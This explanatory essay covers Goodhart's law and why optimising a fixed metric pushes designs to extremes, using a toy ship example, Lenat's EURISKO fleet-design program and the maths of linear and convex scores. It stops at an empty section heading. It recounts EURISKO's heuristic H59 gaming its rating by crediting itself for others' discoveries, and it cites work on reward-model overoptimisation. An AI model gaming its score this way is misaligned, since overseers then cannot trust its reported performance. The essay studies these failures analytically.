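# Why optimising a fixed metric pushes designs to extreme or nearly extreme values

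## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Optimisation is the search for the design that makes some number, called the metric, as large as possible. Engineers optimise the shape of a wing, and AI developers optimise the billions of adjustable numbers inside a language model. People have repeatedly observed that if the metric stays fixed and the search is thorough, the winning design often has some features set as high or as low as the rules permit, or just short of that. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat stated the "nearly extreme" version as a rule in 1983, after his program EURISKO had designed winning fleets for a war game. The observation matters outside engineering because the metric is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure, and stand-ins tend to be least reliable at the extremes.

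A *parameter* is one adjustable feature of a design, such as the thickness of a ship's armour or the length of a chatbot's answer. The *design space* is the set of all combinations of parameter values that the rules allow. A *limit* is the highest or lowest value that a parameter may take. Some limits come from a rulebook and others from arithmetic, such as the fact that the amount allocated to fuel can't be negative. An *extreme solution* is a design with at least one parameter at a limit, and a *nearly extreme solution* is one whose parameters come close to their limits without reaching them. An *interior optimum* is a best design whose parameters are all well away from their limits.

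The *score* is the number the search tries to maximise, and the *true goal* is what the people who set the score want. A *proxy* is a score that people use in place of the true goal because they can measure it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the true goal and the proxy as functions, G and M, over the same set of states. Their regulator does not know G well enough to act on it, so it acts on M instead, keeping only the states where M reaches some threshold c. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a search selects for the score. Raising c increases it, as does comparing more candidates.

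### A ship with ten units to spend

Suppose a designer has 10 units to divide between armour, a, and endurance, e (how long the ship can stay at sea), so that a + e = 10. The score is a, but the true goal is a × e, because a ship is useless if it cannot stay at sea and sinks if it has no armour. As armour goes from 0 to 10 in whole units, the true value runs 0, 9, 16, 21, 24, 25, 24, 21, 16, 9, 0. The best ship has 5 units of each, for a true value of 25. Maximising the score gives a ship with 10 units of armour and no endurance, for a true value of 0.

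Over the first half of that range, armour is a good guide to quality because every added unit makes a better ship. A designer who had seen only lightly armoured ships would have found that armour and quality rose together, and would have had evidence for choosing armour as the score. From the sixth unit on, armour is no longer a good guide.

The example also shows the effect of pressure, which here is the number of designs the search tries. The search draws n designs at random, with every split of the 10 units equally likely and fractions allowed, and keeps the one with the most armour. The average true value of the ship it keeps is 100n / ((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is 16.7 for one or two draws, 15 for three, 7.6 for ten and just under 1 for a hundred. The ship's average armour is 10n / (n + 1), or about 9.1 after ten draws and 9.9 after a hundred. The search ends up near the extreme rather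 than at it because it stops before it has looked at every design.

### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, though his own statement came out of monetary policy and had nothing to do with limits. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that after he joined the Bank of England in 1968, the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. The results, published in 1970, suggested that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank then used this finding as one argument for ending its direct controls on lending, which had bound the main banks more or less continuously since 1939. If the relation was stable, the Bank could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone.

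The reform came in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and the estimated relation broke down within a couple of years of its estimation. Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform. Banks were now free to compete for deposits and offered much better rates on them, so high that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. The relation for narrow money held up. He noticed a similar pattern abroad, where in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

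Goodhart turned this into a joke for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart calls it a "jocular footnote" and finds it slightly odd that his public reputation should rest on it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The British case fits this description well, because the Bank had estimated its relation on data from banks under lending controls and then removed the controls.

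The 1975 version needs the words "tend to", because it would be false as a universal law. The blog post Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reprints a passage in which the economist Noah Smith objects that hand-washing went along with less communicable disease before governments began to require and teach it, and still does. That link probably survived because hand-washing directly reduces disease, which is what governments wanted, whereas the quantity of broad money was a sign of conditions that the banks' own behaviour could change.

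The version most people now quote came later, from other disciplines. Keith Hoskin, writing on the history of accountability, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" (Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*). A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) notes, reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the auditing of British universities (Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*), and one of her examples was that examinations separate candidates less well the more everyone expects a good result. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the sentence to AI benchmarks, arguing that once developers train or tune towards a benchmark, the score comes to reflect the tuning more than the underlying ability.

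Neither wording involves a limit or requires that anyone end up worse off, though retellings often add both. In *Goodhart's Law*, Bloom and Nesov illustrate the law with a story about a Soviet factory that made large numbers of tiny shoes because officials graded it on the number it produced. Shoe size, one parameter of the design, moved towards the bottom of its range, and customers were worse off. In the British case, the chosen measure grew faster than forecast, and no parameter needed to reach a limit.

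### Three claims that can come apart

Three separate claims are at work in stories like that of the shoe factory:

1. The best-scoring design lies at a limit.
2. The proxy is wrong there. It credits that design with more than the design is worth, or puts it ahead of designs that would serve the true goal better.
3. Harder search makes the result worse. Past some point, more optimisation pressure lowers the true goal.

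The ten-unit ship satisfies all of them, which makes it a convenient but slightly misleading example. With small changes to the score or the goal, a design can satisfy some of them and not others.

| Score | True goal | Best-scoring ship (a, e) | At a limit? | Proxy wrong there? | Harder search harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a × e | 10, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| a | a | 10, 0 | yes | no | no |
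| a × e, measured with a small random error | a × e | close to 5, 5 | no | usually | no |
| a, except that 5 and 5 scores 25 | a × e | 5, 5 | no | no | yes, for some searches |
| a⁴ × e | a × e | 8, 2 | no | yes | yes |

In the second row, the ship is a floating battery permanently moored in a harbour. Endurance has no value there, so armour is both the score and the true goal, and 10 and 0 is the right answer. An extreme solution is therefore not, by itself, evidence that something has gone wrong.

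The third row replaces the bad score with an unbiased but imprecise one, such as a sea trial that measures a × e give or take a point. The winner will be a ship near the middle of the range, and its score will usually be too high, because an error in a design's favour helps it win. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as the first and simplest of four forms of Goodhart's law, and as unavoidable with an inexact measure. In their model the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy therefore also selects for noise, so the goal falls short of the score. The designs that pass the threshold are still better on average than those that selection started from. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows that if ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, a fixed fraction ρ² of any gain in the score is real improvement and the rest is noise. With a correlation of 0.7, about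 half of every gain is real however many candidates the search compares, so the real improvement and the noise both grow without bound.

The fourth row is contrived, but it shows that the third claim can hold alone. The score is the correct value, 25, for the best ship and the amount of armour for every other ship. A search that compares all the designs finds the best ship, 5 and 5. A search that starts at 7 and 3, moves one unit at a time and keeps any change that raises the score never reaches 5 and 5. It climbs to 8, 9 and 10 units of armour while the true value falls from 21 to 16, 9 and 0. More steps give a worse ship, even though the score is correct at its maximum. The score must still rank at least one pair of designs on the path wrongly, because it rises while the true value falls.

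In the last row, the score gives too much weight to armour but still counts endurance. Its maximum is an interior optimum at 8 armour and 2 endurance, where the true value is 16. A search that climbs there from 5 and 5 loses 9 points of true value without reaching a limit, so staying away from limits doesn't guarantee safety either.

The second claim is easy to miss in advance because the evidence for a proxy usually comes from ordinary cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference set of cases does not establish that the choice which maximises one will maximise the other. It adds that this does not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always hurts.

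In a milder version of the third claim, further search stops helping but does no harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) keeps only the top fraction of candidates by score and shrinks that fraction towards zero. Depending on how often very large errors occur compared with very large values of the goal, the correlation between score and goal among the remaining candidates can fall to zero, which makes further selection useless, or turn negative, which makes it harmful. The paper calls these the weak and strong regimes. The score keeps rising in both, so someone who watches only the score cannot tell them apart.

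Even under the strong version, a proxy can do good at low pressure, as armour did up to the fifth unit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats pressure as an adjustable quantity and derives both the benefit at low pressure and the harm at high pressure. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If the agent is constrained enough, some proxy with far less information still improves on the present state of affairs. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

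### What different kinds of evidence could establish

Because the claims are separate, evidence for one often doesn't support the others. A case history, such as that of Lenat's fleets, can show that a real search ended at or near the limits and, if the records are good, how it got there. It doesn't show how often this happens. People also retell the striking cases and forget the searches that produced unremarkable designs.

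A mathematical proof can settle the first claim for whole classes of problem by showing where the maximum lies, given the shape of the score and the shape of the design space. Such a proof doesn't involve the true goal, so it can't show whether the extreme design is a bad one, and somebody still has to check that real scores have the assumed shape. The second and third claims need a theory of how proxy and goal are related, and the results depend heavily on its assumptions. Well-behaved noise gives the harmless outcome in the table's third row, while errors with more frequent large values can give the harmful one. Theory can identify the conditions that lead to trouble, but finding out whether a given proxy meets them takes empirical evidence.

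Controlled experiments are the most direct test of the third claim, because an experimenter can raise the pressure in steps and record both the score and the goal at each one. This requires a true goal that a computer or a laboratory can measure, which is missing in the situations people worry about. Gao, Schulman and Hilton faced this problem in 2023 when they optimised against a reward model, a learned model that predicts how people would rate a language model's answers. The proxy score kept rising while the "ground truth" peaked and then fell, but that ground truth was a second, fixed model standing in for human raters. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this caveat also applies to any inference from the result to deployed systems.

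Observations of deployed AI systems have the opposite strengths, because they involve real users and real complaints, and nobody has to invent a true goal. But developers rarely change the optimisation pressure while holding everything else constant, so a fault that seems to come from too much optimisation may come from the data or an unannounced product decision.

Tests of methods that restrain a search address the practical question most directly. If stopping earlier, or penalising designs that differ greatly from ordinary ones, achieves more of the true goal than a full search does, that is good evidence for the third claim in that setting. A failure is harder to interpret, because the restraint may have been too weak or may have limited the wrong parameter.

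## The fleet-design case: EURISKO, 1981–1983

The rule about nearly extreme solutions was a by-product of research on another subject. Lenat, then an assistant professor at Stanford University, wanted to find out whether a computer could discover new concepts and new *heuristics*, rules of thumb about what is worth trying next. His first attempt, the program AM, rediscovered parts of elementary mathematics and then stalled, apparently because it could not produce new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Its successor EURISKO, conceived in 1976, stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that it could modify and test them too. Lenat tried it in eight fields, including set theory, chip design and the design of "naval" fleets, which were really fleets of spaceships in a science-fiction game. *EURISKO*, one of two companion papers he published in 1983, gives the main account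 of the fleet work.

### The game and its design space

The game was *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which each player designs a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits and then fights it against other players' fleets. Over a hundred pages of rules set out what ships may contain and what everything costs. The player chooses each ship's weapons, armour, engines, fuel and backup systems, then combines the ships into a fleet that must satisfy further conditions. For example, ships holding at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel must be able to refuel and to process fuel.

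Most of the choices are trade-offs. For example, a more powerful engine makes a ship faster but may require more fuel, and thicker armour protects a ship but makes it heavier and harder to manoeuvre (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, which draws on an interview with Lenat).

Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship, most with around ten possible values, and up to 100 different ships per fleet. Ten values for each of 50 parameters allow 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, so no computer could try them all, and he thought random sampling was unlikely to succeed. He also found most battles tactically trivial, so the designs of the two fleets largely settled the result before anyone fired. This made the game unusually close to a pure optimisation problem. A fleet's score was its record in simulated battles, and the rules were fixed and simple enough for a computer to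 carry out.

The game's designers had already searched for the best fleet with a detailed linear programming model. Such a model treats the score and the constraints as straight-line functions of the choices, so its solutions tend to lie at the corners of the design space. The designers concluded from their computer runs that the best fleet consisted of about 20 very large ships. Most tournament entrants arrived at something similar.

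### How the search worked

Lenat typed in descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, such as Armor, Agility and Meson Gun, and supplied a starting fleet that looked sensible to him: twenty large ships, fairly fast and moderately armoured, each with one huge gun and some small weapons. This was close to the fleet that the designers' model had recommended. The program then repeated a cycle:

1. It changed the fleet, for example by altering the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and discarded any version that broke the rules.
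2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser and framed several general rules, each of which would have been enough to prefer the winning design.
4. It checked these candidate rules against the records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.
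5. It used the surviving rules to limit the changes it would make in the next round.

The first changes were random, but the results soon showed that fleets with more ships, smaller ships or more armour tended to win. Over many rounds the ships lost agility and gained armour. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The program then kept all the rules involved but lowered their ratings, and tried a very different fleet next, because such a circle suggested that the search was stuck on a local peak.

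Every concept had a number called Worth, between 0 and 1000, that recorded how useful it had proved. The energy gun started at 500. Dozens of simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be invulnerable to energy guns, and almost all the simulated ships then carried that much. Ships armed with energy guns kept losing, and the weapon's Worth fell to 100.

The program found some of its best designs by accident. In one battle, an otherwise awful fleet included a small, extremely agile lifeboat that the winning side could not hit in round after round of firing. The program made it a rule to always include one such ship, and began to look for something that could destroy one. It eventually found an odd vessel with very slow engines, the largest possible guidance computer and a single enormous accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because it could not damage a well-armoured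 ship, but it was very easy to aim.

Lenat put the total at 1,300 hours of computing by 1982, on one or more Xerox machines that he left running overnight. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles before the first tournament. If both numbers are roughly right, an average battle took about eight minutes, which is within the range Lenat gives.

EURISKO's metric was only partly fixed. The rules of battle stayed the same, but each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few randomly chosen ancestors, so the opposition changed as the search went on. A winning fleet was therefore good against the fleets the program had happened to produce. Lenat's choice of starting point probably helped EURISKO against human opponents, since the first fleets it learned to beat resembled those that most of them would bring.

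### The fleet of 1981

Later readers have remembered one of the general rules that came out of this process. Lenat wrote that in almost all fleet-design situations in this game, "the right decision is go for a nearly—but not quite—extreme solution." He gave three examples from the winning fleet. The ships had an Agility of 2, slightly above the minimum. They carried one of each type of small weapon, rather than none or many. The fleet had 96 ships, when the rules allowed 100.

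A players' magazine printed the full design in 1981. *HG Starships*, a 1995 email discussion among Munn, Clark and other players, reproduces what appears to be the same list.

| Class | Ships | Size (tons) | Agility | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | armoured missile ship, the main battle line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | tender |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | carries a large meson gun |
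| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | destroys lifeboats |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | lifeboat that is very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | small armed craft, purpose unclear |

The roles in the last column come partly from *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post that decodes the game's compressed notation for ships. According to the post, the main ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap under the game's rules.

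The 75 main ships were "nearly extreme", at least in agility. The specialists were more extreme, with three classes at an Agility of 0 and one at 6, the highest value in the fleet. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), the second of the two papers, says that almost all the ships had nearly minimal agility but "maximal armor" and maximal weapon variety. Whether a design counts as extreme can therefore depend on which parameter is used to describe it. Having one weapon of each type is nearly extreme if the parameter is the number of weapons, but fully extreme if it is the number of types.

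Lenat does not explain why stopping short of a limit was better than going all the way, but for the small weapons the reason is fairly clear. He mentions that most ships carried a single laser only to absorb damage, because the rules assigned hits unrealistically. Hans Rancke, one of the players in the email discussion, likewise suspected from the list that the "crappy extra weapons" were really a form of armour, since the defender could choose which system in a category a hit destroyed. A ship needed only one cheap laser to get this benefit but got none of it without a laser, so the best number of lasers was one, just above the minimum of zero.

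The choice of 96 ships is harder to explain. Four more Bees, the cheapest craft in the list, would have cost about 0.05 per cent of the budget, so money was probably not the reason for stopping at 96. Perhaps more Bees would have been useless, or another rule prevented adding them. It's also possible that the search hadn't tried 100 ships and ended near the limit for the same reason as the short random search in the ten-unit example.

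Almost all the other entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun, light armour, fairly high agility and many secondary energy weapons. Against such a fleet the usual battle went as follows:

| After exchange of fire | EURISKO's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| start | 96 | 20 |
| first | 81 | 15 |
| second | 70 | 11 |
| fourth | 46 | 1 |
| fifth | not given | 0 |

EURISKO's fleet lost more than two ships for every one it sank. But it had about 100 ships and the opponent had about 20, so after four exchanges EURISKO had lost about half its fleet and the opponent nearly all of his. EURISKO's losses did not carry over to the next round, because the organisers restored each winner's fleet to its original state.

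The tournament, six rounds of single elimination, took place in San Mateo, California, on the weekend of 4 July 1981. Lenat had never played the game or watched anyone play it. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and the later ones resigned during the first or second exchange. In the final he met a fleet much like his own, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons, but without a fast lifeboat or anything that could destroy one. Lenat pointed out that if he began to lose, he could leave only his unhittable ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and restart the battle as many times as it took. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

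### 1982 and after

The organisers changed the rules to remove the features EURISKO had used. For example, they banned repairs to damaged ships, which made the unhittable lifeboat almost worthless. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament, which would have been too little time for the program to settle on a winning design in the first year.

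According to Lenat, many of the specific design rules from 1981 were now illegal or useless, but most of the general ones still held. Using the "nearly extreme" rule, the program quickly designed a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour. Experienced players had jeered at the 1981 fleet because it had hardly any large weapons. They jeered at the new one because it had no armour and no large weapons, even though the new rules had made such weapons much cheaper. The new fleet won, and the opponent in the final again resigned without a shot being fired.

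This is the closest the case comes to testing the rule on new material, because the program had derived the rule under one set of game rules and then applied it under another. Armour went from the top of its range to the bottom in a year, so a designer who knew only that the answer lay near a limit would still have needed the simulations to find out which limit. Lenat described the later ships as "completely unarmored", which puts their armour at the extreme value rather than near it.

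In the paper, finished in the autumn of 1982, Lenat looked forward to the 1983 contest and to a new ban on drop tanks, the external fuel tanks that a ship can jettison. But he told Johnson that the organisers had in effect asked him to stay away, saying they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He did not enter, so there was no third trial.

### What the program had found

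Much of EURISKO's success came from *loopholes*, which are features of the scoring rules that let a design gain score without serving the purpose behind the rules. One loophole concerned casualties. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 to 10. The program designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit then left 100 people, still enough to run the ship, and did not reduce its fighting strength.

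The second paper explains how others came from a very general heuristic, which Lenat labels R7. When an operation takes two inputs of the same kind, R7 is to try using the same thing for both. In arithmetic this turns addition into doubling. The fleet game required each player to keep a minimum share of tonnage away from the fighting, in ships that served as fuel tenders. R7 led to the idea of using warships as the tenders. When ships in the front line had taken moderate damage, they swapped places with the undamaged warships behind. The published rules explicitly allowed the swap, but players had used it only in desperation near the end of a stalemate, when they had little left except tenders.

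The same heuristic suggested making a fighter its own carrier. Each fighter received just enough equipment to reach the battle by itself, which it then jettisoned. For 1982 the organisers outlawed these fighters and slowed the swap. Lenat thought the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One of the new loopholes involved a ship that, once damaged, fired on and sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

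The crew of 101 is a clear case of a loophole without an extreme value, two ideas that retellings of this story tend to combine. It is nowhere near the highest or lowest crew a ship could have, but it is just above a threshold at 100, where one extra person made a large difference to the score. A thorough enough search will find such steps wherever they are. Some are beside a limit, like the step between no laser and one laser, and others are in the middle of a range.

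Steps of this kind may also explain why the designers' linear programming model gave such a different answer. Lenat doesn't say what the model left out, but one built from straight-line relationships cannot directly represent a crew that drops to the next power of ten, or armour that makes a ship immune to a weapon once it is thick enough. If the designers smoothed out such details, the model could not have found the fleets that exploited them.

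Lenat wrote that the search had found no fundamental rules of ship design, only "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules" and unrealistic loopholes, and that the results might be of little use to a real navy. He did not regard this as a failure, since his aim was to win the tournament. He thought the program benefited from lacking common sense. Human players applied rules from real warfare and produced the kind of reasonable fleets the organisers expected, while EURISKO had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

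### How much weight the case can carry

EURISKO's search was biased towards extreme designs. One of its general heuristics, which Lenat calls R9, was to take an interesting function, pick out an extreme part of its range, and study whatever produces those values. AM had found the prime numbers this way, as the numbers with extremely few divisors. Lenat reports that EURISKO used R9 "quite heavily" on fleets, and that this led it to consider ships with extreme values of agility, armour and other features early on. A program instructed to look at extreme designs will find more of its winners among them than a program that searches neutrally.

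This weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. R9 influenced which designs the program tried, but their survival depended on simulated battles, which extreme ships that fought badly would have lost. The starting fleet was also moderate in speed and armour, so the search had to move some distance from it. Measuring R9's effect would require running the same search without it and comparing the results, and Lenat reports no such run.

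Lenat's part in the search is harder to separate out. About every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning, he read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. At eight minutes a battle, he inspected the results roughly once every 90 battles. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and sometimes caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

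Some details in the second paper fit this division of labour. The program found the self-transporting fighter more or less by accident and did not rate it highly, so Lenat must have recognised its value. He also writes that R7 "caused us to consider" the warships that served as tenders. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drift towards extremes came from the battles and how much from a person who was looking for surprising results and kept the heuristics that produced them. His reports also concentrate on what worked. They do not list the extreme fleets that lost, which a reader would need to know to judge how reliable the rule was.

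The opposition may also have been weak. *What is a Safari Ship?*, a long thread on a forum for Traveller players, cites an advertisement in which the publisher listed *Trillion Credit Squadron* among its new games for the summer conventions of 1981. One contributor infers that the competitors must have worked from a preprint or an early copy. EURISKO's entry for the energy gun is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. The basic rules for building ships were older, but nobody had had years to explore this contest, and a player whose computer could fight thousands of battles had a large advantage over players who worked by hand, whatever method the computer used. The victory shows that EURISKO's fleet was better than its rivals' fleets, but not that it was the best possible, which a claim about where optimal designs lie would require.

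*Note to Self* reports, without giving a source, that there were three national tournaments in 1981 and that conventional fleets won the two Lenat did not enter. Those fleets never met EURISKO's, so their wins aren't evidence against its design. But a historian who had only those two results would have concluded that the game rewarded fleets of about 20 large ships.

Lenat mentions that the second-place fleet was similar to his own "though not so extreme". This is the best independent evidence that the rules themselves rewarded armoured ships with few large weapons, since someone without EURISKO had evidently moved in the same direction. It also suggests that R9 and Lenat's morning inspections were not the whole explanation. *Navy Fleet Design and the Lessons of (Science Fiction)* (2025), an earlier post on the same hobby blog, says that the runner-up was a teenager with no university computer.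 That would strengthen the evidence, but the post cites no source.

EURISKO's fleet was the more extreme of the two similar fleets in the final, but they never fought. The opponent gave up when Lenat described what he could do with one unhittable ship and unlimited repairs. The blog conjectures that EURISKO's fleet was slightly weaker in direct combat, because it had spent part of its budget on specialists that the other fleet lacked. If so, a loophole decided the final, and the match is not evidence about whether 96 ships are better than 80, or an Agility of 2 better than 3.

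Later work on the program has done little to settle these doubts. Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, describes Cyrano, a reimplementation of EURISKO at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was interested in how such a program forms concepts that it can build on in later rounds. His examples come from mathematics, where Cyrano starts from operations on sets and arrives at numbers. This work supports Lenat's general claim that a program of this type can extend its own vocabulary, but it provides no evidence about where good fleets lie in their design space.

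Lenat kept the original code private during his lifetime. After his death in 2023, his password-protected files in an archive of Stanford's computers became readable, as *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts. The program now runs again, and seveno4's repository *EURISKO*, which shares its name with the 1983 paper, gives instructions for starting it in a revived version of Interlisp, the dialect of the programming language Lisp that Lenat used. It is less certain whether the fleet experiment can be repeated. The full title of the page that announced the find includes "(+Traveller?)", and even a working copy would lack the decisions that Lenat made each morning. Nobody appears to have published a rerun.

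The surviving fleet list appears to differ from Lenat's account in small ways. Lenat describes the lifeboat as a tiny ship with no offensive weapons, and the lifeboat killer as having no armour. If *Note to Self* has decoded the notation correctly, the Wasps carried missiles and as much armour as the main ships, and the Quellers were armoured too. No class in the list has a crew of 101, though the figure for one class is missing, so the best-known loophole may come from the 1982 fleet or from a design that never went to a tournament. *Note to Self* reports an unsuccessful search for the 1982 list. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the two victories, but they leave only one incomplete list for checking the "nearly extreme" rule parameter by parameter.

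### Whose Goodhart failure it was

People often tell the story as an example of Goodhart's law, but whether it is one depends on whose goal is taken as the true goal. Lenat wanted to win a tournament under the published rules. His score was success in simulated battles under the same rules, which was about as close to his goal as a score can be. It could still have misled him if he had programmed a rule wrongly or if his opponents had brought fleets unlike any in the simulations. But the fleets that won on his computer also won in San Mateo and again the following year. Every loophole helped him as much in the tournament as in the simulation, so for Lenat the extreme fleet was a good fleet, like the all-armour floating battery.

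The rules were a proxy for what the organisers wanted, and Lenat himself remarks that any hundred-page model of the real world is bound to be incomplete. Nobody recorded exactly what the organisers wanted, but it seems to have included plausible space battles and fleets like those a sensible admiral would build. By that standard the winning fleet was poor, and later players have listed its faults. Kenneth Hagler noted in the discussion by Munn and colleagues that none of its ships could jump between stars without their drop tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw to a safe distance and wait 30 days for the whole fleet to run out of fuel. Hagler conceded that this did not matter in a tournament of single battles.

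In *What is a Safari Ship?*, one contributor imagines a tournament in which each fleet must travel to the next star system after a battle and fight again with whatever has survived. Drop tanks would be much less attractive under this rule, since a fleet that could not move on would forfeit the next round. The contributors agree that EURISKO would have produced a very different fleet under such rules. In the actual tournament, endurance and survival had no value beyond the current battle, so the search put almost no resources into them. A parameter that matters to the true goal but not to the score is easy to push to its limit, because lowering it loses no points and frees resources for something that earns them.

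The fleet lay mostly at or near the limits, and the organisers' proxy overrated it. The evidence that harder search made things worse is only suggestive. The search began with the kind of fleet the organisers had in mind and ended, after very many battles, with one they found bizarre. But nobody measured realism along the way, so we can't tell whether it declined steadily or held up until the program found a few particular loopholes. The human entrants, who could compare far fewer designs, mostly produced the sort of fleet the organisers expected. That fits the idea that a weaker search does less damage to a proxy, but the entrants could also draw on knowledge of real navies, which the program lacked.

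Lenat did have a Goodhart failure of his own, inside EURISKO. He used the Worth numbers to judge which heuristics were useful, and the program used them to choose what to try next. H59, one of the first heuristics the program produced, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of a possible 1000. Lenat was excited, but when he examined it he could not see what it did that was so good. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rating system then gave H59 part of the credit for other heuristics' work, although Johnson states that it performed no useful function.

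H59 is in some ways a better example than the fleets, because Lenat set the score and was himself misled by it, and there is no doubt about what he wanted. It does not involve an extreme design, since the heuristic took no parameter to the end of its range and only its score came close to a limit. Lenat found the problem difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually protected a small part of the program so that the rest could not modify it.

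## Mathematics: when the best score lies at or near a limit

EURISKO derived the "nearly extreme" rule from the results of simulated battles, and Lenat gave no general reason why good designs should lie near their limits. There is such a reason for some kinds of score, and it holds whether or not the score measures anything useful.

### Linear scores

A score is *linear* if each extra unit of a parameter always adds the same amount to the score, whatever values the parameters already have. For the ship with ten units to divide between armour, a, and endurance, e, a linear score has the form c₁a + c₂e, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. Suppose the design space also has flat sides, meaning that every rule is a straight-line condition such as a + e = 10 or e ≥ 0, and is bounded, meaning that the rules together keep every parameter within finite limits. Then at least one best design lies at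 a corner of the design space.

The proof starts from the fact that every design in such a space is a weighted average of the corners. The ship's corners are 10 and 0 (all armour) and 0 and 10 (all endurance), and a ship with 7 and 3 is an average that gives the all-armour ship a weight of 70% and the all-endurance ship a weight of 30%. Because the score is linear, the score of an average is the average of the scores. If a design x is the average λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ of the corners v₁ to vₖ, with weights λ that are never negative and add up to 1, then

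f(x) = λ₁f(v₁) + … + λₖf(vₖ).

An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so some corner scores at least as well as x. This is true for every x, so no design scores higher than the best corner.

A design strictly inside the space scores lower than the best corner, unless all designs score the same, because it can be changed slightly in any direction and one of those directions raises the score. Ties can occur along edges. If two corners share the best score, so does every design on the line between them. With the score a + e, every ship gets 10. The *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear problems, moves from corner to corner, so it would still return 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. The extreme answer then comes from the algorithm, since a balanced ship would score just as well.

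The theorem has a stronger consequence when there are many parameters. Suppose a designer can buy any amount of each of 50 components, and every unit of a component adds a fixed amount to the score. Three shared budgets, for money, weight and power, limit the total. At a corner of this space, no more than three components have amounts above zero, so there is always a best ship that leaves out at least 47 of the 50. With a fourth budget, a corner could include up to four components.

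However, a corner of the design space is not always an extreme solution. Suppose that not all ten units have to be used, and that the ship can weigh at most 16 tons, with each unit of armour weighing 2 tons and each unit of endurance weighing 1. Armour can now range from 0 to 8 and endurance from 0 to 10. If the score is 3a + 2e, the best ship has 6 armour and 4 endurance and scores 26. A ship with 8 armour and no endurance scores 24, and one with no armour and 10 endurance scores 20. The best ship is at a corner because it uses all ten units and the full weight allowance, but neither armour nor endurance is at its own limit, so someone who looked only at the parameters would call it a moderate design.

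### Convex scores

The proof also works for scores that reward specialisation. A score is *convex* if the score of an average of designs is never higher than the average of their scores. For example, a² + e² is convex, and it gives 100 to a ship with a = 10 and e = 0 but 50 to a ship with a = e = 5. For a convex score, the equals sign in the proof becomes "less than or equal to", and the best corner still scores at least as high as any other design.

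The mathematician Heinz Bauer extended this result in 1958 to design spaces with curved sides. Under Bauer's maximum principle, a continuous convex score has a maximum at an *extreme point* of the design space, provided that the space is closed, bounded and convex (it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). An extreme point is one that does not lie between two other points of the space. The extreme points of a polygon are its corners, and those of a disc are all the points on its rim.

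The principle implies less about individual parameters when the set of allowed designs has curved sides. Suppose the ship's budget rule is a² + e² ≤ 100, so that each further unit of either feature uses more of the budget than the last. Armour and endurance can each go as high as 10. With the linear score a + e, the best ship has about 7.1 of each and scores 14.1, while a ship at either limit scores 10. The best ship is an extreme point in Bauer's sense, even though it has equal amounts of armour and endurance.

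### Scores that move in one direction

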